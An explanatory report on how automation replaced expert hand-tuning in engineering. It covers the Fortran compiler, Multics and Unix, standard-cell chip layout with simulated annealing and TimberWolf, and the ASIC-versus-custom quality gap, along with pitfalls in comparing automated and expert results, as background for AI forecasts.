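# When automation replaced expert hand-tuning in engineering: quality losses, later catch-up, and what they imply for AI forecasts

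## How automated and expert engineering work are compared

Engineering automation is the transfer of design work from skilled people to software. Programmers began to let software write machine instructions in the 1950s, when IBM released its Fortran compiler, and chip designers later handed much of circuit layout to programs that arrange standard cells. Engineers have since tried self-tuning libraries and, most recently, machine-learning systems. The first automated results were often slower or larger than a good specialist's work, or used more power. Some automated methods later matched or surpassed specialists, and others still have not.

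Forecasters look to past cases of engineering automation for clues about how soon AI systems might take over the work of building better AI systems (AI R&D automation) or designing chips. These cases are useful only to a reader who knows what each comparison measured. Whether software "beats" or "trails" an expert depends on the job, the measure, the effort on each side and the quality of the expert work used for comparison.

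### What an expert tunes by hand

Hand-tuning means improving a design or program by skilled manual work on its details. In a program, a specialist picks the machine instructions, decides which numbers stay in registers and arranges the data so that the processor seldom has to wait. Registers are a few dozen storage slots next to the arithmetic circuits, and they hold the numbers the processor is working on. Fetching a number from main memory takes far longer than reading one from a register, so small, fast memories called caches keep recently used data nearby.

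Most of this effort goes into kernels, the short, heavily used routines on which a larger program's speed depends. Schardl (2023), in *Revisiting Matrix Multiplication*, a lecture at MIT, analyzed one such kernel, which multiplies two matrices of 4,096 rows and columns on a 48-core Intel server. The server's processors have vector instructions that do the same arithmetic on eight numbers at once, but by default the compiler used instructions that handle only four, and Schardl had to set extra options to make it use the wider ones. With either kind, the compiler's code repeatedly read part of the result from memory, added to it and wrote it back. Schardl's code kept a block of the result in registers until the block was finished. In a simplified case with vectors of four numbers, this cut the memory operations needed for sixteen results from 208 to 88. Of the processor's 32 vector registers,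 Schardl used 24 for the block of results, three for one input matrix and one for the other. Schardl's code also copied the inputs into small buffers in the order in which the processor would read them. The compiler's eight-number version took 0.824 seconds and the hand-tuned one 0.052, about a sixteenth of the time.

This kind of tuning is specific to one machine. Schardl also tried a variant that halved the reads from the nearest cache, but it ran slower, at 0.063 seconds, because its extra instructions competed with the arithmetic for the same part of the processor. Newer Intel processors can run some of those instructions in other parts of the chip, so the variant might be the faster version on a newer server.

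In full custom chip design, as Chinnery describes it in *High Performance and Low Power Design Techniques for ASIC and Custom*, engineers enter the circuit by hand and lay out its transistors and wires themselves. They choose the logic, since adders of different structure differ in speed and energy use. They set the size of each cell, a small block of one or a few logic gates, which are made of transistors. They also decide where the cells go and how wide to make the wires; a wider wire has less resistance but takes up more room. Placement matters a good deal in datapaths, the regular structures that process whole words of data, where Chinnery put the wire length from automatic placement at two to three times that from manual placement. Engineers can also design the network that distributes the clock signal, which keeps the parts of a chip in step. In a 32-nanometre manufacturing process,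 the signal's arrival time varied across the chip by 70 to 100 picoseconds with a low-effort automatic network, against 10 to 30 with a custom mesh that took much more work.

### The two automated routes

A compiler is a program that translates human-readable source code into machine instructions. In LLVM, a widely used open-source compiler framework, the code generator starts from an intermediate form of the program that an earlier part of the compiler produced. Instruction selection finds machine instructions that do the same job, and scheduling puts them in order. Until this point, the program can use an unlimited number of virtual registers. Register allocation maps these onto the processor's real registers and, when those run out, adds "spill" code that stores values in memory and loads them back. Some processors constrain this step. For example, the x86 instruction for 32-bit division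 must use two particular registers, so the compiler copies numbers into them and later removes any unnecessary copies. After some late clean-up, the last stage emits the finished code.

These stages cover the expert's decisions about instructions and registers fairly directly. Compilers have been much less able to change how a program lays out its data in memory or to rearrange the calculation, and a large part of Schardl's gain came from those changes.

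Automated chip design starts with a description, in a language such as Verilog, of what the circuit does at each clock tick. Synthesis translates this description into a network of logic cells from a library of standard cells, which are pre-designed blocks of fixed height that software can line up in rows. Place and route then positions the cells and draws the wires between them. Engineers call this process the ASIC flow, after "application-specific integrated circuit".

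OpenROAD, an open-source toolset whose developers aim to produce a finished chip layout in 24 hours without human involvement, follows a typical order. Floorplanning sets the chip's area and lays out its power network. The software then positions the macros, which are large pre-designed blocks such as memories that move as one piece. It spreads the standard cells around them, aligns the cells to a grid, and builds the clock network. Global routing plans the rough course of each wire, and detailed routing draws it exactly. Finally, the software extracts the electrical properties of the drawn wires and checks the timing again. Early errors are hard to correct because badly placed macros leave the later steps little room to recover.

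### Quality gap and crossover

Engineers usually judge a chip by its power use, speed and silicon area, known together as power, performance and area (PPA), and a program most often by its running time. The quality gap is the ratio between expert and automated results on a stated measure, for the same job. In Schardl's kernel, compiled code took about 16 times as long to run as hand-tuned code, so the gap in running time was about 16. The same chip can have a large gap in power and almost none in speed, so a gap means little unless its measure is given.

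Crossover is the point at which automated results match or beat the best expert work actually available for the job. Chinnery listed nine sources of the custom designer's advantage, from processor organisation to wire sizing, and observed that custom teams typically lack the people to exploit all of them. Automated work can therefore match or beat the design a company has the resources to make while remaining behind what the same engineers might have produced with unlimited time.

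### Best result, or best result for the effort

Two different comparisons are often treated as one. The first compares the best automated result with the best expert result, regardless of the effort each took. The second compares what each method produces for the same effort. They can give very different answers. For example, suppose one team makes a circuit block by hand and another makes the same block with the ASIC flow.

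| Invented example | Hand-made | Automated | Automated ÷ hand-made |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area (arbitrary units) | 100 | 120 | 1.2 |
| Clock speed (GHz) | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Effort (engineer-months) | 16 | 1 | 0.0625 |
| Speed per unit of area | 0.0100 | 0.0067 | 0.67 |
| Speed per engineer-month | 0.0625 | 0.8 | 12.8 |

The expert's block is better on every quality measure, and the automated block delivers only two-thirds of the speed per unit of area. Per engineer-month, however, the automated block is 12.8 times ahead. The numbers are invented, but the effort ratio is realistic. Chinnery estimated that the ASIC flow has roughly 16 times the design productivity (finished design per engineer per unit of time) of full custom work. Programmers face the same trade-off. In *A Relative Development Time Productivity Metric for HPC Systems*, Funk, Kepner and colleagues worked on a measure for high-performance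 software that weighs ease of development against execution speed.

Speed per engineer-month is a crude way to express equal effort, however. Sixteen blocks at 0.8 GHz do not add up to one block at 12.8 GHz, and a customer who needs 1.0 GHz cannot use a slower block, however little work it took. A stricter test gives both teams the same number of months. The hand-design team would have nothing finished after one month, but sixteen months would give the automated team time to rewrite its circuit description and rerun the tools many times, or to design fifteen other blocks. If ten months of such revision brought the automated block up to 1.1 GHz, it would be faster than the hand-made one after eleven months of work, with no improvement in the software.

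Production volume also matters, because a company pays for design once but for silicon with every chip. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an engineer-month costs $20,000 and the extra area adds one cent to each chip. If automation saves $300,000 in design, the extra area cancels that saving after 30 million chips. A maker of a few thousand specialised chips could therefore sensibly choose automation, while a maker of phone processors facing the same quality gap could sensibly choose hand design. For forecasters, this means that employers may stop paying for hand work in most jobs long before software produces the best work in any of them.

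### How a comparison can mislead

A baseline is the result against which researchers compare a new method, and a weak one makes the new method look better than it is. The best count of the problem comes from outside chip and compiler design. In *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, McGreivy and Hakim (2024) reviewed articles that used machine learning to solve the equations of fluid flow and related problems. Of the 76 that claimed to outperform a standard numerical method, 60 used a weak baseline. Some compared a rough learned solver with a highly accurate conventional one, although the conventional solver can also run much faster at lower accuracy. Others used an old or inefficient conventional method. McGreivy and Hakim therefore recommend comparing new methods with efficient ones, at equal accuracy or equal running time. They re-ran ten of the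 articles' comparisons with stronger baselines, and the baseline did better in seven. Because they mostly chose highly cited articles, seven in ten does not estimate the rate for the whole field, but these were the results that other researchers were most likely to build on.

*A Plea for Neutral Comparison Studies in Computational Sciences* (2012) points out that researchers may bias a comparison unintentionally, by choosing poor settings for rival methods or a variant that specialists in the method know to be inferior. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, sets the standard that a strong baseline gets at least as much care and computing power as the method under test. A weak baseline can also favour the human side, for example when an expert times hand-tuned code against compiled code with optimisations switched off.

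Even careful people can misjudge these comparisons. On an earlier server, Schardl's course had timed a hand-written matrix multiplication program at 0.39 seconds and Intel's own tuned mathematics library at 0.41, with one multiplication per run. When Schardl repeated the multiplication within a single run, only the library's first call was slow, and later calls took about 0.30 seconds. On the newer server, the hand-written code beat the library on 48 cores and lost to it on 24.

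A different trap is the proxy objective, a quantity that is cheap to compute and that software optimises in place of the real goal. In chip placement the usual proxy is half-perimeter wirelength. For each group of points that a wire must connect, the software draws the smallest rectangle around them and adds its width to its height:

wirelength = sum over all connections of (max x − min x) + (max y − min y)

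Chen and Han (2026), in *PPAPlace*, tested how well this sum predicts a finished chip. They made 20 placements for each of ten circuits, ran every one through the full flow, and compared the ranking by wirelength with the ranking by final timing, meaning how badly the slowest signal missed its deadline. The average rank correlation was −0.03, so wirelength was practically useless for predicting timing. Its advantage is speed, since scoring a placement takes less than 0.01 hours, against an average of 3.7 hours for the full flow. Stopping after global routing took 0.20 hours and gave a correlation of 0.86. All 200 placements came from one program with altered settings, and wirelength might have predicted timing better across a more varied set.

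Many researchers use a version that takes even less computation because it counts only the macros. *BBOPlace-Bench* (2025) explains that a chip may have several hundred macros and millions of standard cells. *Benchmarking End-To-End Performance of AI-Based Chip Placement Algorithms* (2024) reports that the full estimate correlates strongly with final wire length, while the macro-only version correlates only weakly. In *EGGPlacer* (2026), the macro-only version had a correlation of −0.474 with final wire length, though only among four variants of a single method.

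*See it to Place it* (2026) treats wirelength as the standard objective for placement because long wires physically cause delay and increase power use. It also notes that many public test circuits lack the factory data needed to calculate timing and power at all. Shorter wires generally help, but the slowest path limits the clock speed, and total wirelength is a poor guide to the delay on that path. Claims about the quality of a finished chip therefore need figures from the finished chip, not just a lower wirelength.

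Comparisons between chips from two factories also mix the designers' skill with the factories', because smaller or better transistors speed up any design. Chinnery attributed up to a twofold difference in speed between typical ASICs and custom chips to process technology and its variation, and noted that Intel's process was then about a year ahead of other chipmakers'. Anyone who compared an Intel processor with an automated design from another factory would have credited some of that lead to hand layout. One remedy is to hold the process fixed. Kuon and Rose did this in *Measuring the Gap between FPGAs and ASICs*, which compared reprogrammable chips with standard-cell chips, both in 90-nanometre technology. Another is to state speed in units that scale with the process. Designers commonly use the "fanout-of-4" delay, the time one simple gate takes to drive four copies of itself.

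Finally, the two designs may have had different goals. *Basilisk* (2024), which describes an open-source processor chip, reports that the same synthesis software could produce either a minimal-area version whose slowest path took 13 nanoseconds or a notably larger one whose slowest path took 10.4. The designers chose the smaller version. Comparing it with an expert design built for speed would overstate the shortest delay the software could achieve by about a quarter. *An ASIC Design Flow for High-Level Synthesis of Asynchronous Circuits* (2026) describes a similar spread for chips that work without a central clock, with the fastest versions using more area and power. Studies that record only one measure cannot detect such trade-offs. *Low-level optimizations in high-level HDLs* (2026) compares more than a thousand circuits and finds hand-written Verilog smaller than circuits generated from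 Clash, a more abstract design language. It considers an opposite trend in speed or power very unlikely because the hand-written logic was much simpler, but it measures only area.

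## Compilers replace hand-written machine code, 1954 to the 1990s

### What programmers believed in 1954

Before 1954 almost all programmers wrote in machine language, or in assembly language, which gives each machine instruction a short name. The work was hard partly because many computers lacked circuits for floating-point arithmetic, which scientists use for very large and very small numbers. Many also lacked index registers, which let a program step through a list of numbers by adjusting an address each time round a loop. John Backus, the IBM programmer who led the team that built Fortran, wrote in *Programming in America* (1976) that programmers fitted their work into a tiny memory and used every trick they could think of to justify the cost of running the machine.

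Several groups tried to lighten this work with what they called automatic programming. Knuth and Trabb Pardo (1976) traced about twenty early languages and systems, some only designs on paper. Interpretive systems were the most popular kind in use. One of them, Speedcoding, which Backus wrote for the IBM 701, gave programmers an imaginary computer with floating-point instructions and index registers. The real machine had to decode each imaginary instruction and run a subroutine to carry it out. At MIT, Laning and Zierler wrote a system that accepted algebraic formulas, but it slowed the Whirlwind computer about tenfold.

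*The History of FORTRAN I, II, and III* (Backus, 1981) puts the usual loss at a factor of five or ten, *Automatic Programming* (Backus, 1958) at two to ten, and *The Start of the ALGOL Effort*, a history of a rival language, at up to five. These losses led programmers to conclude that software could not write efficient programs. They also knew from their own struggles with loops and addresses how much ingenuity those took. Enthusiasts added to their doubts by advertising systems as having almost human understanding when they were clumsy and full of exceptions.

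The case for automation was economic. Backus estimated that a computer centre's programmers cost at least as much as its computer, and that debugging took a quarter to a half of the machine's time. Programming and debugging could therefore make up three-quarters of the cost of running a computer, and that share would rise as machines became cheaper.

### How slow arithmetic hid poor code

Users could see that the early systems were slow, but not how badly they handled everything except arithmetic. On a machine without floating-point circuits, each floating-point addition or multiplication needed a subroutine, and these subroutines took most of the running time. A system could therefore handle loops and addresses inefficiently without adding much to the total.

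Suppose, as an invented example, that the floating-point subroutines take 100 units of time for each number in a list, whether a person or an automatic system wrote the program. The loop and address work takes 5 units in the hand-written program and 20 in the automatic one. The automatic program then takes 120 units against 105, which is 14 per cent longer. If floating-point circuits ten times as fast replace the subroutines, the totals fall to 30 and 15, and the same automatic program takes twice as long as the hand-written one.

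The IBM 704, announced in 1954, had floating-point circuits and index registers, features that Speedcoding and similar systems had been written to imitate. Backus put the speed-up in floating-point work at tenfold, "leaving inefficiencies nowhere to hide". A translator for the 704 therefore had to handle loops and addresses nearly as well as a skilled programmer did, or customers would notice the inefficiency at once.

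### The Fortran team's target

Backus proposed the project that became Fortran to his manager at IBM in late 1953. The team wanted the compiler to produce programs almost as efficient as hand-coded ones on virtually every job. They feared that customers would reject Fortran if, in its first months, it turned a reasonable scientific program into machine code that ran only half as fast as the hand-coded version. They therefore treated designing the language as the easy part and building the compiler as the real problem.

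In a preliminary report of November 1954, Backus's team promised that compiled programs would run about as fast as hand-coded ones. Backus later admitted that this promise rested more on faith than on knowledge. The team also predicted that the compiler could apply long, complex techniques that a human coder would lack the time or inclination to use. When Backus and two colleagues described the plans to customers who had ordered an IBM 704, most did not believe them. The team told customers that the compiler would be ready in about six months and repeated that estimate for more than two years. They released the compiler in April 1957, after about 18 person-years of work.

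### What the compiler did

*The FORTRAN Automatic Coding System* (Backus, Beeber and colleagues, 1957) described the compiler's six sections. The first translated formulas. It found repeated expressions so that the finished program would calculate each only once, and it reordered operations to reduce memory accesses. Loops were harder, because scientific programs spend much of their time stepping through tables of numbers.

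Fortran stored a matrix as one long list, column after column. If each column has 20 entries, the entry in row I and column J lies

(I − 1) + 20 × (J − 1)

places from the first. The simplest translation works out this formula, with its multiplication, at every reference. A good hand coder saw that moving from column 5 to column 6 always shifts the position by 20, whatever the row, and just added 20 to the previous address. The Fortran compiler did the same for any subscript under the control of a DO statement, which repeats a block of instructions while a counter rises in fixed steps.

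The method also covered more complicated subscripts. Take a table with three subscripts, the third of which is 6K + 5, and call its first two dimensions d₁ and d₂. If a DO statement raises K by n, the position shifts by

6 × d₁ × d₂ × n

When all these numbers were constants, the compiler calculated the product during translation. When any were variables, it generated instructions to calculate the product while the program ran.

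The compiler then had to decide where to put those instructions. If an outer loop runs 100 times and contains an inner loop that also runs 100 times, an instruction inside the inner loop runs 10,000 times. In the outer loop it runs only 100 times, and ahead of both loops only once. The compiler put each calculation in the outermost place where the quantities involved no longer changed. This caused a problem when a program jumped out of a loop early. The compiler usually reset an inner loop's counter at the end of that loop, so it also had to add a reset after every early exit. In some cases it detected that two nested loops ran through a whole matrix in storage order, and replaced them with one pass through a list.

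The 704 had only three index registers. Two of the team's programmers, Nelson and Ziller, had planned to choose registers while translating the loops, but soon found they could not do it well. Backus suggested that their section of the compiler generate code for an imaginary 704 with unlimited index registers, and that later sections fit the result to the real machine. LLVM divides the work the same way today, using virtual registers.

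To fit the program to three registers, the compiler had to estimate which parts would run most often. Lois Haibt's section divided the program into basic blocks, stretches of code with one entrance and one exit. It then simulated a run, using random numbers to choose the direction of each branch, and counted how often control passed from each block to the next. Programmers could improve the estimate by stating how often they expected a branch to go each way.

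Sheldon Best's section started with the busiest of these links and worked outwards along the busiest paths, keeping track of what each of the three registers would hold. When an instruction needed a value that no register held, the compiler looked ahead in the program to find the register whose contents it could best spare, and marked a load from memory at that point. This pushed loads and stores into parts of the program that seldom ran. For code without branches, Best's rule for choosing a register matched one that the computer scientist Laszlo Belady proved optimal in 1965.

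The compiled code surprised even the team, who found jumps that matched no statement in the original program. The same DO statement might produce no instructions in one place and many scattered ones in another. Backus judged that no other compiler handled loops and table references as well until the middle and late 1960s. He was judging a project he had led, but *The Fortran I compiler* (2000), an article in a computing journal, calls the compiler the first demonstration that software could generate efficient machine code from a high-level language.

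### How good the evidence is

In 1957, Backus and colleagues described a programmer who took a one-day course, read the manual and wrote a job in four hours, using 47 Fortran statements. The 704 translated them in six minutes into about 1,000 instructions. The first run gave wrong output, and the programmer found the faulty statement, rewrote it and got a correct program. The programmer guessed that hand coding might have taken three days, plus an unknown time for debugging, and would not have made the program appreciably faster.

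The team warned that one case seldom gives a good measure of a system, especially when the system's makers choose the case. Nobody wrote the hand-coded version, so the three days and the equal speed were both one programmer's estimates. The team also called the job "rather simple".

A year later, Backus reported better evidence on cost. The Service Bureau Corporation, which did contract programming, had kept careful records of many jobs in both Fortran and symbolic machine code. Each debugged instruction cost about a quarter as much on average with Fortran, and programs for the same job were about equally long. The firm may have given its harder jobs to its assembly programmers, so Fortran may not have caused the whole difference. Backus gave no timings and wrote only that users had found Fortran programs about as fast as hand-coded ones.

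Customers adopted Fortran quickly. In April 1958, over half of 26 surveyed IBM 704 installations used it for more than half of their problems. This shows that they found the speed of its programs acceptable, though the labour it saved would have justified a modest loss of speed.

In *FORTRAN* (1964), Backus and Heising wrote that users usually got a program that compared well with hand-coded ones, provided they formed their loops with DO statements and wrote no wasted steps into the program. The team had decided early on that the compiler could not treat every loop well. Suppose a loop refers to the entry in row I and column J of a table, and also adds some function of K to J. To find out whether J rises in even steps, the compiler would have to trace every change to K and check the function's definition. The team chose to rely only on DO statements, so users could see which loops would run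 fast.

They restricted the language for the same reason. The counter in a DO statement could change only by a constant amount. A table could have at most three subscripts, because each extra subscript greatly multiplied the cases the compiler had to distinguish. Fortran came close to hand coding partly because programmers described their problems in a form the compiler could handle.

Compilation was also slow. Backus and Heising reported that the 704 took about a minute to translate a program containing only the word STOP. One large early program took 20 minutes to compile, and the compiler used 10 of those minutes to plan the use of index registers, though the program needed none. For a short program that would run once, translation could take a large part of the total time.

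### Operating systems: Multics and Unix

Scientific programs suited Fortran because they consisted largely of formulas and regular loops. An operating system, the software that shares a computer among programs and users, has few of either. A developer of the Multics operating system recalls on the website Multicians that almost all operating systems in the early 1960s were written in assembly language because developers thought compiled code was too slow. One exception was the operating system for the Burroughs B5000 computer, which the company had written in a version of Algol.

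MIT, Bell Laboratories and General Electric began Multics in 1964 and chose PL/I, a large new language from IBM. Fernando Corbató, an MIT professor and one of the system's designers, gave the reasons in *PL/I As a Tool for System Programming* (1969). He expected the system to change continually and 10 to 20 per cent of the staff to leave each year, and compiled programs were easier for newcomers to read. In his experience, programmers finished about the same number of debugged lines per day in any language, and each PL/I statement became about ten machine instructions. Even if half of those instructions were waste, a programmer would still do roughly five times as much work in a day.

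Corbató also argued that a loss of speed would do limited harm. The supervisor, the central part of an operating system, took between 10 and 50 per cent of a computer's time, so doubling its speed by hand coding would save between 5 and 25 per cent of the machine's time. The time spent running users' own programs made the supervisor's slowness less noticeable, much as the time spent in floating-point subroutines had made inefficient code less noticeable before the 704.

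The team hired a firm to write the compiler, but the firm failed to deliver, so two researchers at Bell Laboratories wrote a temporary one, which took over 15 months instead of the planned six. Corbató estimated that the compiled code was about two times worse than hand code, largely because the compiler kept repeating calculations it had already done. A good programmer's first attempt was worse, perhaps 5 to 10 times as poor as hand code. Corbató blamed this mainly on programmers who did not realise how much work a short statement could trigger. One programmer declared a table of 37-bit items on a machine with 36-bit words, so every item straddled a boundary. The team later made the compiler print "IDIOTIC" beside such code.

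Another developer, whose account is also on Multicians, compiled a couple of large programs and found that about a tenth of the code consisted of jumps. Each procedure began by jumping through its whole length to set things up. Multics kept most programs on a drum or disk and fetched only the pages they needed, so this setup forced it to fetch nearly every page. As with the 704, an inefficiency that had been harmless on earlier hardware now slowed programs down.

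To reduce the losses, the team drew up a restricted version of the language that left out the constructs the compiler handled worst, and checked that important modules kept to it. They also replaced the compiler. Freiburghouse, in *The Multics PL/1 Compiler*, called the new one probably the first PL/I compiler to produce fast code. In 1972 Corbató, Saltzer and Clingen, in *Multics*, reported that practically every module ran better after the change, although the new compiler accepted almost the whole language.

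Redesign brought larger gains. One programmer cut the code that managed the paging drum from 50,000 words to 10,000 in less than a month. Two others halved an input and output control program in under two months, partly by dropping about a tenth of its features, and made it five to ten times as fast in critical places. Corbató and colleagues concluded that restructuring code improved speed more than recoding it in assembly language. They were judging from experience, since nobody redesigned the same modules in assembly language for comparison. Their conclusion is consistent with how much a small team can change in a month when the code is short enough to read.

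By 1972 Multics had about 1,500 modules, of which roughly 250 were in machine language. Most of these were tables of data or tiny routines that carried out one privileged instruction. The team had rewritten only half a dozen areas from PL/I into machine language for speed, including the code that allocates the processors, the code that responds to signals from devices, and the central path for fetching missing pages. The team had also rewritten several other programs from machine language into PL/I to make them easier to maintain.

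Unix, a much smaller system from Bell Laboratories, made the change all at once. Dennis Ritchie and Ken Thompson reported in *UNIX Time-Sharing System* (1974) that they had rewritten it from assembly language into C during the summer of 1973. The new version was about a third larger, which they considered quite acceptable because it was much easier to understand and modify and could do more. For example, it could run several programs at once and let users share one copy of a program's code.

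The added functions took up some of that extra third, so the switch to C probably increased the size by less than that. Ritchie and Thompson did not compare the speed of the C and assembly versions, and a comparison would have been hard to interpret because the two versions did different things.

### Who kept writing assembly

Compiled code caught up with ordinary hand-written code at different times for different work. For scientific programs with regular loops on the 704, users reported that this happened around 1957 or 1958. Most programs never received a specialist's full attention, whereas the compiler applied the same optimisation methods to every loop it could analyse.

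Later compilers did not always meet that standard. IBM's developers wanted a single Fortran IV compiler that would both translate quickly and produce fast programs, and Backus judged the code it produced worse than that of the Fortran II compiler, released in 1958.

For operating systems, the gap between compiled and hand-written code was still about twofold in 1969, but it no longer determined the choice of language. Corbató noted that even skilled system programmers who knew the machine well did not want to work in machine language because they made too many mistakes.

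The later crossover for general-purpose software is harder to date. A fair measurement needs compiled and assembly versions of the same program, and once teams wrote in C from the start, few had reason to write an assembly version too. By the 1990s most programmers used assembly language only for short pieces of code, if at all. Some of these pieces needed instructions that the compiler could not generate. Others ran so often that a small saving mattered, as in the half-dozen areas of Multics and the numerical kernels that specialists still tuned by hand for scientific libraries.

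## Standard cells and automatic layout, 1980s to 2003

When chip makers adopted standard cells, engineers gave up the freedom to shape every transistor and wire, and the remaining choices were simple enough for a program to make. Fortran's restricted loops relied on a similar tradeoff.

### What a standard-cell library restricts

Because standard cells share one height, the power lines at the top and bottom of each cell in a row connect automatically to those of its neighbours. Placement then only requires choosing a row for each cell and a position along it. The uniform height also leaves part of a simple gate's cell empty, and a very large transistor has to be split to fit. Chinnery and Keutzer's *Overview of the Factors Affecting the Power Consumption* describes a processor called iCORE whose designers built their own library, which included taller cells with larger transistors for the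 slowest parts of the circuit. The library made the chip 20 per cent faster and took about two person-years to design.

A library also offers each gate in only a few sizes. A larger gate drives a long wire faster but puts a heavier load on the gate before it, so the best size depends on the surrounding circuit. Custom designers can pick any width, but Chinnery, Nikolić and Keutzer report in *Achieving 550 MHz in an ASIC Methodology* that the library behind a fast Texas Instruments disk-drive chip had three or four sizes of most gates. With so few sizes, the library's makers can measure every cell's delay and power in advance, and software can time a whole chip by adding up figures from a table. However, the software often has to use a larger gate than necessary. In one set of signal-processing circuits, a library with more closely spaced sizes cut power by 13 per cent.

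Some of the loss blamed on the cell library came from the software that chose cells from it. For 20 years, commercial sizing programs had used much the same approach, repeatedly changing whichever single gate offered the best immediate trade-off between delay and power. Chinnery and Keutzer wrote a program that considered the whole circuit at once, and it cut power by an average of 16 per cent on their test circuits.

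The restriction on circuit style reduces performance the most. Standard cells almost always use static logic, in which one group of transistors pulls a gate's output up to the supply voltage and a matching group pulls it down to ground. The pull-up transistors are about half as fast as pull-down transistors of the same width, so designers make them wider, which slows the gate that drives them. Dynamic logic omits most of the pull-up transistors. Instead, the clock charges a point inside each gate in advance, and the pull-down transistors then either drain that point or leave it charged. The point can drain only once per clock cycle, so a brief false signal or electrical noise from a nearby wire can leave a wrong answer until the next cycle.

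Custom designers prevent such errors by controlling the layout around each dynamic gate. The ASIC flow gives engineers too little control over the final layout to do this, so library makers leave dynamic logic out. Static cells tolerate noise well enough that software can place almost any two side by side. Circuits without dynamic logic can be much slower. In one comparison of 64-bit adders in the same process, a dynamic adder took 6.8 fanout-of-4 delays and the fastest static one took 12.5. The dynamic adder also used nearly twice the energy, 34 picojoules against 18, so custom designers tend to reserve dynamic logic for critical paths, the slowest routes through the circuit.

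### Placement by simulated annealing

Even in rows, a thousand cells have too many possible arrangements to try them all. A simple program might start from any arrangement, swap cells at random, and keep the swaps that shorten the wires. It soon reaches an arrangement that no single swap improves, although much better ones exist.

Kirkpatrick, Gelatt and Vecchi (1983), in *Optimization by Simulated Annealing*, borrowed a remedy from physics. A melted substance forms an orderly crystal if it cools slowly and a flawed one if it cools fast. In their method, the program makes a random move and calculates Δ, the resulting change in cost. For placement, the cost is mainly the estimated length of the wires. The program keeps every move that does not raise the cost, and keeps a move that does raise it with probability

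P = exp(−Δ/T)

T is a control number called the temperature. The program accepts a move that adds 10 units of wire about 90 per cent of the time when T is 100, 37 per cent of the time when T is 10, and about once in 22,000 tries when T is 1. It starts with a high T, so cells move freely, then lowers T in small steps, settling the broad arrangement first and the details later, until nothing changes.

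Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested simulated annealing by dividing a microprocessor of about 5,000 gates between two chips. Each signal that crosses from one chip to the other needs a pin on both. A random division needed about 3,000 pins per chip, and a program that accepted only improvements ended at about 700. The division found by annealing needed 353 on one chip and 321 on the other.

They then rearranged 98 chips on a ceramic module from IBM's 3081 computer. After 250,000 attempted swaps and 12 minutes of computing, the estimated wire length was about 10 per cent below that of the original design, and the worst congestion was about 30 per cent lower. The original module was most crowded in the middle, probably because its designers had put the chips with the tightest timing there. The annealing program optimized wire length and congestion but not timing, so its task was easier than the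 designers'.

### TimberWolf and the Intel circuit

*The TimberWolf Placement and Routing Package* (Sechen and Sangiovanni-Vincentelli, 1985) applied annealing to standard cells. TimberWolf starts from a random arrangement and uses half-perimeter wirelength as the main term in its cost function. Most moves shift one cell to a new place, about one in six swap two cells, and some flip a cell over.

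Cells differ in width, so a swap often makes two of them overlap. Shifting the rest of the row to make room would disturb many good positions. TimberWolf instead allows overlaps and adds a penalty that grows roughly with the square of the overlap, which eliminates the overlaps as the temperature falls. It also limits how far a cell may move and tightens that limit as the temperature falls, because long moves are rarely accepted at low temperatures. At each temperature the program tries at least 100 moves per cell. It then multiplies the temperature by a number between 0.80 and 0.95, cooling most slowly while the cost is dropping fastest. It stops when the cost has stayed the same for three temperatures in a row. The largest test circuit, with 2,700 cells, took 75 million moves and about six and a half hours on an IBM mainframe.

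Engineers at Intel compared the TimberWolf program with their own hand placement of a 1,000-cell circuit. TimberWolf's version made the finished chip 10 per cent smaller and needed 30 per cent fewer route-throughs, the gaps that let a wire cross a row of cells. This was an early case of automation beating experts, but a narrow one, because the engineers were also arranging standard cells, not drawing custom transistors by hand.

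Three other companies had similar results. At Hughes Aircraft, TimberWolf's layout of a 1,000-cell circuit was 6 per cent smaller than the manual one. On a Honeywell circuit board with 613 parts, TimberWolf used 10 per cent less wire than the manual placement. At American Microsystems, TimberWolf laid out a 1,500-cell circuit in 20 hours on a VAX minicomputer. A team there spent about four months laying out the same circuit by hand, then gave up because its deadline had arrived and the finished layout looked likely to be 10 per cent larger than TimberWolf's.

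The American Microsystems circuit also gives a rough idea of how much annealing improved automatic layout. TimberWolf's layout was 30 per cent smaller than the one from the company's existing placement program. If the hand layout would have been 10 per cent larger than TimberWolf's, the existing program's layout was about 30 per cent larger than the hand layout. Annealing therefore made automatic layout slightly smaller than hand layout, but this comparison covers only one circuit, and the hand layout was unfinished.

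Sechen and Sangiovanni-Vincentelli reported all these results themselves, each from a single circuit, and gave little information about speed. A year later, *TimberWolf3.2* (Sechen and Sangiovanni-Vincentelli, 1986) reported area savings of 15 to 75 per cent on numerous industrial circuits. In the 2020s, researchers still ran annealing as a competitor to learned placement programs.

### The gap with custom chips around 2000

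TimberWolf could beat people who worked with the same cells, but designers who were free to choose their own circuits, clocks and transistor sizes still had a large lead 15 years later. *Closing the gap between ASIC and custom* (Chinnery and Keutzer, 2000) examined why custom chips ran so much faster than ASICs from the same manufacturing process. *Reducing the Frequency Gap Between ASIC and Custom Designs* (2001), by Rich, Parker and Schwartz of Intel, quoted the result as a gap of about eight times. Eight seems to be the top of the range, since Chinnery and Keutzer later gave it as three to eight times. In 2001, Chinnery and colleagues estimated the gap at two to five times for good automated designs, and by 2013 Chinnery judged it to be below twofold. The estimates from around 2000 differ partly because carelessly designed ASICs were much slower than carefully designed ones.

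*Closing the power gap between ASIC and custom* (2005) reports that ASICs use three to seven times as much power as custom chips. The table lists the main causes of the speed and power gaps, with speed estimates from Chinnery and colleagues and power estimates from Chinnery and Keutzer. Each number is the maximum factor by which one cause could make an ASIC slower or more power-hungry than a custom chip.

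| Group | Cause | Speed, poor ASIC | Speed, best ASIC | Power, typical ASIC | Power, excellent ASIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Pipelining and similar choices | 4.2 | 1.0 | 5.1 | 1.9 |
| Architecture | Clock network and storage elements | 1.4 | 1.15 | counted above | counted above |
| Circuit style | Static logic only | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Layout | Floorplanning and placement | 1.25 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
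| Layout | Transistor and wire sizes | 1.25 | 1.05 | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| Manufacturing | Variation between chips | 2.0 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| Voltage | Running at a lower voltage | – | – | 4.0 | 1.0 |

The speed figures for a poor ASIC multiply to about 28, far more than any measured gap, so no real design can have had the maximum loss on every line. The figures for the best ASICs multiply to about 2.2.

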